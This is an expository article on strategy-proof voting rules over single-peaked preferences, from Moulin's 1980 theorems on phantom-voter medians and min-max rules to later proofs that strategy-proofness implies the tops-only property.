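# The tops-only property of strategy-proof rules on single-peaked domains, from Moulin (1980) onward

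## What it means for a rule to use only the voters' peaks

Social choice theory studies rules that turn the preferences of several people into one collective decision. Such a rule has the tops-only property when its outcome depends only on each voter's most-preferred alternative. It is strategy-proof when no voter can get an outcome she prefers by misreporting her preference. The two properties are closely connected when the decision is about a single quantity, although their definitions don't suggest it. Economists have worked out this connection in a series of theorems from Hervé Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980) to work of 2026.

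### Choosing a point on a line

In the basic problem, a group has to choose one point on a line, and the choice applies to every member. The point may be a tax rate, a town's spending on parks, the temperature of a shared office or the location of a bus stop on a long street. *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (De, Panda and Pramanik, 2026) uses a common formal version, in which a society of n voters picks the level of a public good from a closed interval. The examples here use the interval [0, 10].

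Each voter has a preference, which is a ranking of all the alternatives that may contain ties. Her preference is single-peaked if she has one best point p, called her peak, and alternatives get strictly worse for her as they move away from p in either direction. That is, if y < x ≤ p or p ≤ x < y, she strictly prefers x to y. For example, if her preference over office temperatures is single-peaked at 20 degrees, she prefers 18 to 15 and 23 to 26.

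The Scottish economist Duncan Black introduced the idea of single-peaked preferences in 1948. He expected them in some important practical problems, and Vlek's lecture *Duncan Black* (2009) gives numerical quantities such as the legal school-leaving age as the typical case. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) gives tax rates as a case where the assumption roughly holds. The assumption can fail even for a simple quantity such as school spending. A parent has two peaks if she prefers either excellent state schools or very cheap ones to mediocre ones, because she would pay for a private school if the state schools were mediocre.

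A profile is a list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of reported preferences, one for each voter. A rule f assigns one outcome to every profile. Most of the literature calls such a rule a "social choice function". The domain is the set of preferences that voters may hold and report, and in the basic model it contains every single-peaked preference.

The range of a rule is the set of outcomes that it selects at some profile. A rule that always selects 5 has the range {5}, and a rule that selects voter 1's peak or 8, whichever is lower, has the range [0, 8]. A rule is onto if its range contains every alternative. The rule that selects the lowest peak is unanimous, meaning that if all voters share the same peak, the rule selects it. It is therefore also onto, since any alternative can be the shared peak. It is anonymous as well, because exchanging reports among the voters does not change the lowest peak. A rule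 that always selects voter 1's peak is not anonymous, because the outcome changes if voters 1 and 2 have different peaks and swap reports.

A rule is efficient if it always selects an outcome for which no alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. With single-peaked preferences, this means the outcome must lie between the lowest and highest peaks, a condition De and colleagues also use. If the peaks are 2, 4 and 9, an outcome of 1 is inefficient because all three voters prefer 2. An outcome of 6 is efficient because lowering it hurts the voter at 9 and raising it hurts the voter at 2. Every efficient rule is therefore unanimous, and every unanimous rule is onto.

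A rule is strategy-proof if, for every voter i with true preference Rᵢ and whatever the others report, the outcome when she reports Rᵢ is at least as good for her, judged by Rᵢ, as the outcome of any other report. A rule is manipulable if even one voter can gain by lying at one profile. The constant rule is strategy-proof because reports have no effect on the outcome. The rule that always selects voter 1's reported peak is also strategy-proof, because voter 1 gets her peak by reporting truthfully and nobody else has any influence.

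### What two voters with the same peak can disagree about

Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, states that preferences with the same peak order the alternatives on each side of it in the same way, but may differ when they compare a point on one side with a point on the other. Suppose two voters both have their peak at 4. The first judges every outcome by its distance from 4, so she prefers 2 to 7. The second minds a shortfall twice as much as an excess, so he finds 2 as bad as 8 and prefers 7. They still agree that 3 is better than 1 and that 5 is better than 8, because single-peakedness alone settles those comparisons.

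A tops-only rule ignores these comparisons across the peak. If the only options are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and no voter is indifferent between any two of them, there are 210 single-peaked rankings with the peak at 4, one for each way of merging the four points below the peak with the six above it. A tops-only rule treats all 210 alike. Formally, f(R) = f(R′) whenever every voter has the same peak in profile R as in profile R′. Such a rule needs only one number from each voter instead of a ranking, and this is how Moulin set up his problem in 1980. Some papers call the same property "peaks-only" or "tops-onlyness".

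### The mean and the median

Suppose three voters have peaks at 2, 4 and 9. The rule that selects the mean of the peaks gives (2 + 4 + 9)/3 = 5. This rule is tops-only, onto, unanimous, anonymous and efficient. But if the voter at 9 reports 10, the outcome rises to 16/3, or about 5.33. That point lies between 5 and her peak, so she prefers it however she ranks points on opposite sides of her peak. The voter at 2 can also gain by reporting 0, which lowers the outcome to about 4.33, and the voter at 4 can get exactly 4 by reporting 1. If all three adjust to one another, the reports can settle at 0, 2 and 10, where nobody gains by changing her own report alone. The outcome is then 4, while the mean of the true peaks is 5.

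The median of the peaks 2, 4 and 9 is 4, and no voter can gain by lying. If the voter at 9 reports any peak of 4 or more, the outcome stays at 4. If she reports a peak below 4, the median moves down, away from her true peak. Similarly, the voter at 2 can change the outcome only by reporting a peak above 4, which moves the median up, away from hers. The voter at 4 already has what she wants. The same reasoning covers any odd number of voters, since a voter whose peak is not the median can move the median only by reporting a point on the other side of it, which moves it further from her peak. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) works through a similar example and adds that the argument also covers rules that choose the lowest peak, the second-lowest, or the peak at any other fixed position in the order.

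The mean is not the only tops-only rule that voters can manipulate. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, discusses a rule that selects x if every voter reports x and otherwise keeps a fixed status quo. This rule is tops-only, anonymous and unanimous. If the status quo is 0 and the peaks are 4, 4 and 9, truthful reports leave the outcome at 0, but the voter with peak 9 can obtain 4, which she prefers, by reporting 4.

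The tops-only property does not imply strategy-proofness. The central question in the literature after 1980 is the converse, whether a strategy-proof rule must be tops-only. An example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a rule selects the lowest peak if voter 1 prefers 0 to 10, and the highest peak otherwise. This rule is efficient and onto, but it is not tops-only, because voter 1 can have her peak at 4 and rank 0 and 10 either way. Now suppose her peak is 4, the other voters' peaks are 2 and 9, and she prefers 0 to 10 but also 9 to 2. (Her satisfaction might fall slowly from 4 to 9 and steeply after that.) The rule selects 2 if she reports her preferences truthfully, but it selects 9, which she likes better, if she claims to prefer 10 to 0. She can gain by lying because the rule depends on how she compares points on opposite sides of her peak.

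Weymark (2004), in *Strategy-Proofness and the Tops-Only Property*, counts it among the field's main lessons that a decision procedure must ignore most of the information about preferences if nobody is to be able to manipulate it. One example doesn't prove this for all rules. But if every strategy-proof rule does use only the voters' peaks, Moulin lost no generality by restricting his theorems to rules that take only peaks as votes.

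### Black's median, and why the domain has to be restricted

Black arrived at the median by studying majority voting. He supposed that a committee puts every motion against every other, and looked for one that defeats each rival by a simple majority (later called a Condorcet winner). With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median peak is that motion. If m is the median peak and a is any alternative below it, every voter whose peak is at m or higher prefers m to a, and these voters are a majority. The same argument works in reverse for an alternative above m. In the example, 4 beats 5 with the votes of the voters at 2 and 4, and it beats 3 with the votes of those at 4 and 9. When the number of voters is even, the two middle peaks can tie, and Black let one person break the tie. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that the result does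 not extend to candidates who differ in more than one dimension.

Majority voting uses voters' whole rankings. If three voters have peaks at 2, 4 and 9, the vote between 2 and 7 depends on which of the two the voter at 4 prefers. Her peak doesn't determine this, because the two points lie on opposite sides of it, but 4 wins overall either way. Vlek lists as one consequence of Black's theorem that the actual shape of the preference curves has no influence on the outcome. In this one case, then, the tops-only property was proved from the beginning rather than assumed.

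Accounts differ on who first showed that the median rule is strategy-proof. Weymark credits Black, while Moulin's *One dimensional mechanism design* (2015) credits Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson (1961). Vlek's reading of Black's 1948 paper is compatible with both accounts. On this reading, Black thought it reasonable to assume that members vote according to their valuations, so he did not study manipulation, but his theorem implies that no voter or group can get a motion they prefer by voting differently. Dummett and Farquharson also conjectured that such a guarantee is impossible in general.

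Gibbard, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Satterthwaite, in *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions* (1975), proved that if voters may hold any preference, every strategy-proof rule with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets her best alternative among those outcomes. A strategy-proof rule with three or more possible outcomes and no dictator therefore requires a restricted domain of preferences.

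The median rule is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked, but it can be manipulated when other preferences are allowed. Suppose the voter with peak 9 ranks 2 above 4, which single-peakedness forbids because 4 lies between 2 and 9. If the other two voters report 2 and 4, she can report 2 instead of 9 and move the median from 4 to 2, which she prefers. Excluding such preferences removes her reason to misreport. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011) note in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* that a strategy-proof rule stays strategy-proof when the domain shrinks, and a manipulable rule may become strategy-proof. There is no guarantee in advance that the rules that become strategy-proof are all tops-only.

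### Two definitions of the property

Authors define "tops-only" in two ways. Under the first definition, the outcome depends only on each voter's best point among all the alternatives, which for single-peaked preferences is her peak. Weymark (2011), Massó and Moreno de Barreda, and most recent work use this definition. Under the second, which Weymark used in 2004, the outcome depends only on each voter's best points within the range of the rule. If the range is [0, 8] and a voter's peak is 9, the relevant point is 9 under the first definition and 8 under the second.

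For strategy-proof rules, the two definitions coincide when the range is a closed interval [a, b]. A voter with peak p then has exactly one best point in the range, which is p if p lies in [a, b], a if p is lower, and b if p is higher. This point is the median of a, b and p. Voters with the same peak therefore have the same best point in the range, so a rule that is tops-only on the second definition is also tops-only on the first.

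Conversely, a strategy-proof rule that uses only the voters' peaks depends only on each voter's best point in its range, but this can fail without strategy-proofness. Consider the rule that takes the mean of the peaks and replaces any result below 2 by 2 and any result above 8 by 8. It depends only on peaks, and its range is [2, 8]. If a voter's peak moves from 0 to 1, her best point in that range is still 2, but with the other peaks at 4 and 9 the outcome moves from about 4.33 to about 4.67. A strategy-proof rule cannot behave like this. A voter whose peak is at or below the lower end of the range prefers lower outcomes to higher ones throughout the range. If reporting two such peaks gave different outcomes, she would prefer the lower outcome whichever peak was hers, so she would gain by lying when her true peak gave the higher one. The same holds at the upper end, and changing one voter's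 report at a time extends the argument to whole profiles.

The definitions can differ when the range has a gap, because two voters with the same peak inside the gap may prefer opposite edges of it. "Tops-only" without qualification means the first definition, which uses each voter's best point among all alternatives.

The median formula also settles the converse, that strategy-proofness implies the tops-only property, for a single voter. A strategy-proof rule must give her the best point in its range, because otherwise she would submit whichever report yields it. If the range is [a, b], that point is the median of a, b and her peak p, so it depends only on her peak. With two or more voters, fixing the reports of all but one leaves the last voter facing a strategy-proof one-voter rule. But nothing shown so far guarantees that the outcomes open to her form an interval, or that they don't depend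 on how the others rank points on opposite sides of their peaks. A proof of the converse for two or more voters has to establish both.

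## Moulin's 1980 theorems on rules that take only peaks as votes

Moulin's theorems avoid both difficulties because a voter in his model reports only her peak. A rule is a function f from the list of reported peaks x = (x_1, …, x_n) to an outcome, so the theorems assume the tops-only property. Papers such as *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability* (Arribillaga and Massó, 2016) and *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) still list this assumption as a separate condition when they restate the theorems.

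Moulin proved three characterisations. Each one identifies all the rules that have a given list of properties.

| Properties of a rule that takes only peaks | Rules that have them | Constants to choose |
|---|---|---|
| strategy-proof | min–max rules | 2ⁿ, one for each subset of voters |
| strategy-proof and anonymous | median of the n peaks and n + 1 fixed points | n + 1 |
| strategy-proof, anonymous and efficient | median of the n peaks and n − 1 fixed points | n − 1 |

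Moulin took the whole real line as the set of alternatives. In his 2011 paper, Weymark proved versions of all three results for any set of at least two points on the line. The examples below use the interval [0, 10].

### Medians with phantom voters

Suppose three voters report their peaks, and the rule adds the fixed points 3 and 7 and selects the median of the five numbers. If the peaks are 2, 5 and 9, the five numbers are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the outcome is 5, which is also the median of the peaks alone. If the peaks are 1, 2 and 9, the five numbers are 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9, and the outcome is 3, which is not any voter's peak.

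Moulin called the added points fixed ballots. They are now better known as phantom voters, a name that goes back to Border and Jordan's *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (1981). The rule counts them as the peaks of extra voters whose reports never change.

The phantoms determine how far a group of a given size can move the outcome. In the example, a single voter who reports 0 keeps the outcome at 7 or below, whatever the other two report. Two voters who report 0 keep it at 3 or below. The outcome is below 3 only if all three voters report peaks below 3.

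Several familiar rules are phantom medians. For an odd number of voters, (n − 1)/2 phantoms at 0 and the same number at 10 cancel out and leave the median peak. For any number of voters, k − 1 phantoms at 10 and n − k at 0 give the kth-lowest peak. With an even number of voters, one phantom at c and the rest split equally between 0 and 10 give the median of c and the two middle peaks. The phantom at c settles the tie that Black left to one person.

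Moulin concluded from the theorem with n − 1 phantoms that, if preferences are single-peaked, "it makes little sense to object against the Condorcet procedure", meaning the choice of the median peak, or against one of its phantom variants. But these variants range from selecting the lowest peak, when all the phantoms are at 0, to selecting the highest, when they are all at 10. Strategy-proofness, anonymity and efficiency together therefore don't favour the middle voter, and a group needs some further reason to choose a particular phantom median.

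In *New characterizations of strategy-proofness under single-peakedness* (2023), Jennings, Laraki and colleagues give such a reason for spacing the phantoms evenly. With three voters, these phantoms are at 10/3 and 20/3. If every voter reports either 0 or 10, the outcome equals the mean of the reports, so two reports of 0 and one of 10 give 10/3. They prove that no other strategy-proof rule is proportional in this way. They also show that if the peaks are uniformly distributed, even spacing gives the lowest expected sum of squared distances between the outcome and the peaks. The mean minimises that sum at every profile, so by this measure evenly spaced phantoms come as close to the mean as strategy-proofness allows.

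The number of phantoms matters because n + 1 phantoms can determine the median regardless of the n voters' peaks. If all n + 1 are at 5, the outcome is always 5, which is inefficient when everyone's peak is 2. With n − 1 phantoms, at least n of the 2n − 1 numbers are at or below the median. At most n − 1 of these are phantoms, so at least one voter's peak is at or below the outcome. By the same count, at least one peak is at or above it. The outcome therefore lies between the lowest and highest peaks, as efficiency requires.

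Conversely, suppose a rule with n + 1 phantoms is efficient. If every voter reports 0, the outcome must be 0. The median of n zeros and n + 1 phantoms is the lowest phantom, so it must be at 0. Similarly, the highest phantom must be at 10. These two phantoms cancel out in the median, leaving n − 1 phantoms.

### One parameter for every group of voters

A rule that is not anonymous can give some voters more influence than others. Moulin's general formula allows for this with a parameter a_S for every subset S of the set N of voters, including the empty set and N itself:

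f(x) = min over all S ⊆ N of max{x_i for i in S, a_S},

where a_T ≤ a_S whenever S ⊆ T. To find the outcome, take the largest number among a group's peaks and its parameter, do this for every group, and select the smallest result. The empty group has no peaks, so its value is just a_∅.

Arribillaga and Massó equivalently describe this outcome as the lowest point z for which some group has all its peaks and its parameter at or below z. A larger group has the same or a lower parameter, so it can bring the outcome down further. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti had already given an equivalent formulation in terms of winning coalitions in 1993.

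Take two voters with a_∅ = 10, a_1 = 3, a_2 = 7 and a_12 = 0. If voter 1's peak is 2 and voter 2's is 9, the four values are:

- 10 for the empty group
- max{2, 3} = 3 for voter 1 alone
- max{9, 7} = 9 for voter 2 alone
- max{2, 9, 0} = 9 for both voters together

The smallest value is 3, so that is the outcome. If the voters swap peaks, the values become 10, 9, 7 and 9, and the outcome is 7. The rule is not anonymous, because when the other voter's peak is at the top of the scale, voter 1 can lower the outcome to 3 but voter 2 can lower it only to 7.

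Each parameter a_S is the outcome when the members of S report 0 and everyone else reports 10. Any group that includes someone from outside S then has the value 10. A group T inside S has the value a_T, which is at least a_S, so the smallest value is a_S. In the example, a_1 = 3 is the outcome when voter 1 reports 0 and voter 2 reports 10. On an unbounded line there is no lowest or highest report, so Weymark obtains the parameters as limits, as the reports of S go to minus infinity and the other reports go to plus infinity.

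This interpretation makes it easy to write a known rule in Moulin's form.

| Rule on [0, 10] | Parameters |
|---|---|
| always 5 | a_S = 5 for every S |
| kth-lowest peak | a_S = 10 if S has fewer than k members, otherwise 0 |
| voter 1's peak | a_S = 0 if S contains voter 1, otherwise 10 |
| voter 1's peak or 8, whichever is lower | a_S = 0 if S contains voter 1, otherwise 8 |

Border and Jordan give the example of the Iranian Consortium, a group of oil companies that in 1954 adopted a rule for setting Iran's total annual output. Each company voted for a level, and its vote was weighted by its fixed share of output. The outcome was the highest level that companies holding at least 70 per cent of the shares had voted to meet or exceed. Suppose three companies hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent and vote for 6, 4 and 8. The companies voting for 6 or more hold only 65 per cent, so the outcome is 4.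 In Moulin's formula, a_S is the top of the scale if the members of S hold at most 30 per cent, and the bottom otherwise.

The parameters a_N and a_∅ also determine the range of a min–max rule. No group's value is below a_N, and the empty group's value is a_∅, so every outcome lies in [a_N, a_∅]. If all voters report the same point in this interval, the rule selects it, so the range is the whole interval. A min–max rule is therefore onto exactly when a_N = 0 and a_∅ = 10. Weymark shows that it is also efficient under this condition.

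### Why nobody gains by misreporting

A voter can manipulate the mean of the peaks by exaggerating her own peak. Border and Jordan call a rule uncompromising if exaggeration has no effect. If a voter's report is above the outcome, she can replace it with any other report at or above the outcome without changing the outcome. If her report is below the outcome, the same is true of any report at or below it.

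Min–max rules are uncompromising. Let z be the outcome. Then every group's value is at least z, and some group M has value exactly z.

Suppose voter i has reported a point above z. She is not in M, because otherwise M's value would be above z. If she changes her report to any r ≥ z, M still has the value z. Other groups without her keep their old values, and groups that include her have values of at least r, so the smallest value is still z.

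Now suppose she has reported a point below z. Every group that includes her has a value of at least z, so that value must come from another member's peak or from the group's parameter. That number is still the largest if she changes her report to any r ≤ z, so no group's value changes and the outcome stays at z.

The rule is therefore strategy-proof. If a voter's true peak is above the outcome z, any report at or above z leaves the outcome unchanged. A report below z cannot raise the outcome, because lowering a report never raises any group's value, so the outcome either stays at z or moves further from her peak. The same argument, with the directions reversed, applies to a voter whose peak is below z. A voter whose peak is z already gets her preferred outcome.

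Border and Jordan prove that every uncompromising rule is strategy-proof, without using the formula. Suppose the outcome is z, a voter's peak is above z, and some report r below z raises the outcome to z′. Since r is below z′, any other report up to z′, including z, would also give z′. But since the voter's peak is above z, any report at or above z, including z itself, must leave the outcome at z. This is a contradiction, so no such r exists.

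Moulin noted that his theorems also hold for group strategy-proofness, which means that no group can make all its members better off by misreporting together. This follows from the formula. If every member of a group prefers some higher outcome to z, all their peaks are above z, so none of them belongs to M. M's value therefore stays at z, and the outcome cannot rise. If they all prefer a lower outcome, all their peaks are below z. Each value in the formula then comes from a parameter or from the peak of someone who is not misreporting, so it stays at z or above and the outcome cannot fall.

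Jennings and colleagues show that under an uncompromising rule, when one voter moves her report by some distance, the outcome moves by at most that distance. As she moves her report along the line, the outcome is constant at first, then equals her report, and then is constant again, though one or more of these stages may be missing. The graph has corners where the stages meet. Border and Jordan prove that an uncompromising rule that is differentiable everywhere, and so has no corners, must be constant or dictatorial. This excludes every smooth compromise between voters, including weighted means.

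### Why no other rule is strategy-proof

The other half of Moulin's general theorem is that every strategy-proof rule that takes only peaks has a min–max formula. With one voter, the main step is to show that the range has no gaps. Suppose a rule can select 3 and 7 but nothing in between. A voter with her peak at 5 may prefer 3 to 7 or 7 to 3. Her truthful message is 5 in both cases, so the rule selects the same outcome. In at least one case, that outcome is not the best available to her, and she can gain by sending a different message.

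The range must also include its endpoints. If it contained points arbitrarily close to 8 but not 8 itself, a voter with her peak at 8 could always change her message to bring the outcome a little closer. The range is therefore a closed interval [a, b]. As with full rankings, the voter gets the median of a, b and her peak x, or min{b, max{x, a}}. This is the min–max formula for one voter, with a_∅ = b and a_1 = a.

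Moulin's proof for larger groups omits many details, and Weymark completes it with an induction on the number of voters. On [0, 10] the step is short, because voters can report the endpoints. Assume that the theorem holds for n voters, and take a strategy-proof rule for n + 1. If the first n reports are x, the last voter faces a one-voter rule, so her report y gives

f(x, y) = min{β(x), max{y, α(x)}}.

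Here α(x) is the outcome when the last voter reports 0, and β(x) is the outcome when she reports 10. Both are strategy-proof rules that take only the peaks of the first n voters, so by assumption both have min–max formulas. Each group that excludes the last voter gets its parameter from β, and each group that includes her gets the parameter that α gives to the rest of the group. Then f(x, y) is the smallest value among all groups drawn from the n + 1 voters, which is the formula for the larger electorate. The parameters are in the right order because α(x) is never above β(x).

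In the two-voter example, if voter 1 reports x_1, voter 2 gets α(x_1) = min{7, x_1} by reporting 0 and β(x_1) = max{x_1, 3} by reporting 10. When voter 1 reports 2, voter 2 can obtain any point in [2, 3], and with a peak of 9 she gets 3. When voter 1 reports 9, voter 2 can obtain any point in [7, 9], and with a peak of 2 she gets 7. Writing both functions as one-voter min–max rules recovers all four parameters. β(x_1) = min{10, max{x_1, 3}} gives a_∅ = 10 and a_1 = 3, and α(x_1) = min{7, max{x_1, 0}} gives a_2 = 7 and a_12 = 0.

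The proof uses Moulin's assumption that voters report only peaks to establish the two facts that were missing for rules that use whole rankings. The last voter's options form an interval because she, too, reports only a peak. Those options depend only on the other voters' peaks because the other voters report nothing else.

### From the min–max formula to the median

Moulin gave separate proofs for his median theorems and his min–max theorem. Weymark's contribution was to derive the medians from the min–max formula.

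If a min–max rule is anonymous, two groups of the same size must have the same parameter. Each parameter is the outcome when one group reports 0 and everyone else reports 10, and exchanging reports among the voters turns one such profile into the other. Write b_k for the common parameter of all groups with k members, so that b_0 ≥ b_1 ≥ … ≥ b_n. Among the groups of size k, the one with the k lowest peaks has the smallest value. If x_(k) is the kth-lowest peak, the formula reduces to

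f(x) = min{b_0, max{x_(1), b_1}, …, max{x_(n), b_n}}.

This is the median of the n peaks and the n + 1 numbers b_0, …, b_n. Weymark proves this using the fact that the median of 2n + 1 numbers is the smallest of the maxima of all sets of n + 1 of them. This fact holds because the n + 1 lowest numbers have the median as their maximum, and no other set of that size has a lower maximum.

Among the sets that contain k peaks and n + 1 − k of the b's, the one with the lowest maximum has the k lowest peaks and the lowest b's, which are b_k, …, b_n. Its maximum is the larger of x_(k) and b_k, or just b_0 when k = 0. These maxima are the terms of the reduced formula.

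For the rule with three voters and phantoms at 3 and 7, the parameters are b_0 = 10, b_1 = 7, b_2 = 3 and b_3 = 0. Peaks of 2, 5 and 9 give min{10, 7, 5, 9} = 5, and peaks of 1, 2 and 9 give min{10, 7, 3, 9} = 3, as before. Each phantom's position is the outcome for a particular split of votes between 0 and 10. The outcome is 7 when one voter reports 0 and two report 10, and 3 when two report 0 and one reports 10.

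### Deriving both results from phantom functions

Jennings and colleagues derive the median and the general formula from a single theorem about extreme votes. For each group H, let α(H) be the outcome when the members of H report 10 and everyone else reports 0. They call α a phantom function and require only that α(H) never falls when H gains members. Its values are Moulin's parameters relabeled, with α(H) = a_S when S is the set of voters outside H. In the two-voter example, α is 0 for the empty group, 7 for voter 1, 3 for voter 2 and 10 for both.

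Moulin (1980) proves that every phantom function belongs to exactly one strategy-proof rule, because a strategy-proof rule that takes only peaks must be uncompromising. Suppose a voter's peak is 4 and the outcome is 6. Some preferences with a peak at 4 rank even 0 above 6, and the outcome is also 6 if she has one of these, since the rule uses only her peak. She therefore must not be able to bring the outcome below 6 by changing her report.

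A report r of 6 or less also cannot lead to an outcome above 6, such as 8. If it did, a voter whose true peak was r would get 8 by telling the truth and 6 by reporting 4, and she would prefer 6 because it lies between r and 8. So every report of 6 or less leaves the outcome at 6.

If the outcome is z, we can therefore move every report above z to 10 and every report below z to 0 without changing the outcome. If nobody's peak is z, every report is now 0 or 10, so z is one of the values of α. If some peaks are at z, moving them to 0 cannot raise the outcome and moving them to 10 cannot lower it, so z lies between two values of α.

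The outcome z is the largest y for which α(H(y)) is at least y, where H(y) is the group of voters whose peaks are at or above y. As y increases, this group shrinks and α(H(y)) falls or stays the same. With peaks of 2, 5 and 9 and phantoms at 3 and 7, two voters have peaks at or above 5, and α for a group of two is 7, so 5 satisfies the condition. Just above 5, only one voter remains and α drops to 3, so no higher point satisfies it and the outcome is 5.

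A point y passes the test exactly when some group H has all its peaks at or above y and α(H) ≥ y. In general, the outcome is therefore the largest value, over all groups H, of the smaller of α(H) and the lowest peak in H. This max–min formula mirrors the min–max formula, and Weymark notes that either can replace the other.

The same test gives a median formula that does not require anonymity. Let α_k be the value of α for the group with the k highest peaks. The outcome z is the median of the n peaks and α_0, …, α_n. To see this, suppose h voters have peaks at or above z. Since z passes the test, α_h is at least z, and so are α_(h+1), …, α_n. These n − h + 1 values and the h peaks make n + 1 numbers at or above z. A similar count gives n + 1 numbers at or below z, so z is the median of all 2n + 1 numbers.

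In this formula, the phantoms can move when the order of the voters' peaks changes. In the two-voter example with peaks (2, 9), voter 2 has the higher peak, so the phantoms are 0, 3 and 10 and the median is 3. With peaks (9, 2), the phantoms are 0, 7 and 10 and the median is 7. If the rule is anonymous, α depends only on the size of the group, so the phantoms stay in place and the formula becomes Moulin's median with n + 1 phantoms. Ching had published a median formula with movable parameters in 1997.

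The median form is also much faster to compute. In an earlier version of the paper, Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) compare the number of steps each formula requires. The max–min formula has one term for every group of voters, so it has more than a billion terms for 30 voters. The median formula needs only the voters' order and 31 values of α.

### What richer ballots might allow

Moulin's theorems describe every strategy-proof rule in which voters report only their peaks. They leave open whether more rules would be strategy-proof if voters submitted whole rankings. The proofs depend on the restriction to peaks at one step, the argument against gaps in the range. There, two voters with a peak at 5 disagree about 3 and 7 but have to cast the same vote. If the ballot included that comparison, a rule could give each of them the outcome she prefers, and the argument would fail.

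Some further strategy-proof rules become possible when votes can convey more than peaks. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between 0 and 10 by majority. A voter never loses by voting for the outcome she prefers, so the rule is strategy-proof. But two voters with peaks at 4 may vote differently, so the outcome depends on more than peaks. This is not a min–max rule, because the range of a min–max rule has no gaps.

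The majority rule never selects a point between 0 and 10. Border and Jordan concluded in 1981 that a strategy-proof rule cannot use comparisons across the peak when every point is a possible outcome. They also concluded that Moulin could have assumed unanimity instead of restricting ballots to peaks.

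## 1983 to 1993: the property is proved instead of assumed

Border and Jordan let voters report whole preferences and derived the tops-only property from strategy-proofness and unanimity. Their paper, circulated in 1981 and published in 1983, covers decisions about one quantity and decisions about several at once, such as a town's spending on parks and on libraries.

For a strategy-proof rule on this domain, unanimity and onto-ness are equivalent. Suppose some profile gives the outcome p, and voter 1 switches to a preference with its peak at p. The outcome must stay at p, because otherwise she could get p by reporting her old preference. Once every voter has switched, all the peaks are at p and the outcome is still p.

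### From unanimity to peaks on a line

Border and Jordan begin with voters who rank points by distance from their peak. The peak then determines the whole preference, so every rule is tops-only, and they set out to show that a strategy-proof and unanimous rule is also uncompromising.

Suppose the outcome is 4 and a voter moves her report from 8 to 6, towards the outcome. If her true peak is 6, she must not gain by reporting 8, so the new outcome must be at least as close to 6 as 4 is, which puts it between 4 and 8. If her true peak is 8, she must not gain by reporting 6, so the new outcome can be no closer to 8 than 4 is. Only 4 meets both conditions, so the outcome does not change.

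The outcome therefore never lies above the highest peak. If it did, the voters could move their reports up to the highest peak one at a time without changing the outcome, and the result would violate unanimity. By the same argument, it never lies below the lowest peak.

A voter who moves her report away from the outcome could still make the outcome jump. For example, a rule might select 3 if the highest peak is at most 5, and 7 otherwise. This rule is strategy-proof when voters care only about distance from their peaks, because the switch comes at 5, which is equally far from 3 and 7. But it is not unanimous, and unanimity prevents such jumps. Suppose the outcome is 4, the highest peak is 6, and the outcome changes once the voter with that peak reports a peak above 7. If her peak were 7, she would have to be indifferent between the old outcome and the new one, so the new one must be 10. A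 report just above 7 would then put the outcome above every reported peak, which is impossible. Border and Jordan extend the argument to the other voters by induction.

The last step allows all single-peaked preferences. Suppose a voter gets the outcome 6 by reporting the distance preference with its peak at 4, but would get 2 by reporting another preference R with the same peak. Since the rule is uncompromising for distance preferences, she would also get 6 by reporting the distance preference with its peak at 2. If that were her true preference, she could report R and get 2, her favourite point, so the rule would be manipulable. If R led instead to 4, or to a different point on the same side of 4 as 6, both preferences would rank the two outcomes the same way, and a voter whose preference led to the worse one would gain by reporting the other. R must therefore lead to 6 as well. Replacing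 one voter's preference at a time gives the tops-only property for whole profiles.

### One rule for each dimension

When there are m quantities to decide, an alternative is a point x = (x₁, …, x_m). Border and Jordan assume that each voter has one ideal point and that moving straight towards it is always an improvement. They also assume that preferences are separable, so a voter's ranking of two levels of park spending, for example, does not depend on the level of library spending. The utility function −Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − pⱼ)², where p is the ideal point and the weights aⱼ are positive, satisfies these assumptions.

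They prove that a rule for such voters is strategy-proof and unanimous exactly when it consists of m separate one-dimensional rules, each strategy-proof and unanimous. The rule for each quantity uses only the voters' ideal levels of that quantity. For example, a town could choose the median peak for parks and the lowest peak for libraries. If three voters have the ideal points (2, 8), (5, 1) and (9, 4), the outcome is (5, 1). Nobody can gain by lying, because a voter's report about parks affects only park spending, and separability means she wants that spending closer to her ideal whatever happens to libraries.

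On a line, every strategy-proof and onto rule is efficient, but this fails in several dimensions. Suppose voter 1 decides on parks and voter 2 on libraries, and their ideal points are (2, 8) and (8, 2). The outcome is (2, 2), but if both voters care only about straight-line distance, they both prefer (5, 5). Nehring and Puppe, in *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting Rules*, show that in two dimensions the coordinate-wise median is the only anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof rule. They also correct Border and Jordan's claim that only dictatorial rules are both efficient and strategy-proof, which holds in more than two dimensions but not in two.

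The positive result requires separable preferences. Suppose the two voters are as before, except that voter 1 wants 0.1 more for parks for every unit by which library spending falls short of 8. When voter 2 asks for 2 on libraries, voter 1 can obtain any level of park spending by reporting a separable preference, so a strategy-proof rule must give her the best of these points, (2.6, 2). If voter 2's utility is −(x₁ − 8)² − (x₂ − 2)², asking for 1.5 on libraries instead of his ideal 2 raises park spending to 2.65 and his utility from −29.16 to about −28.87. Border and Jordan prove that if voters may have quadratic preferences with such interactions, however small, only dictatorial rules are strategy-proof and unanimous.

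The decomposition can also fail when the domain is too small. If all voters rank points in the plane by straight-line distance, no pair of axes is special. Border and Jordan construct a strategy-proof rule for two such voters that does not split into two one-dimensional rules under any choice of axes.

### Dividing a fixed amount

Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, derived a similar property for a different kind of decision. A group has to divide a fixed amount of something, such as the hours of work in a joint business, and each member has a single-peaked preference over her own share. Efficiency requires that nobody gets more than her peak if the peaks add up to more than the total, and that nobody gets less than her peak if they add up to less.

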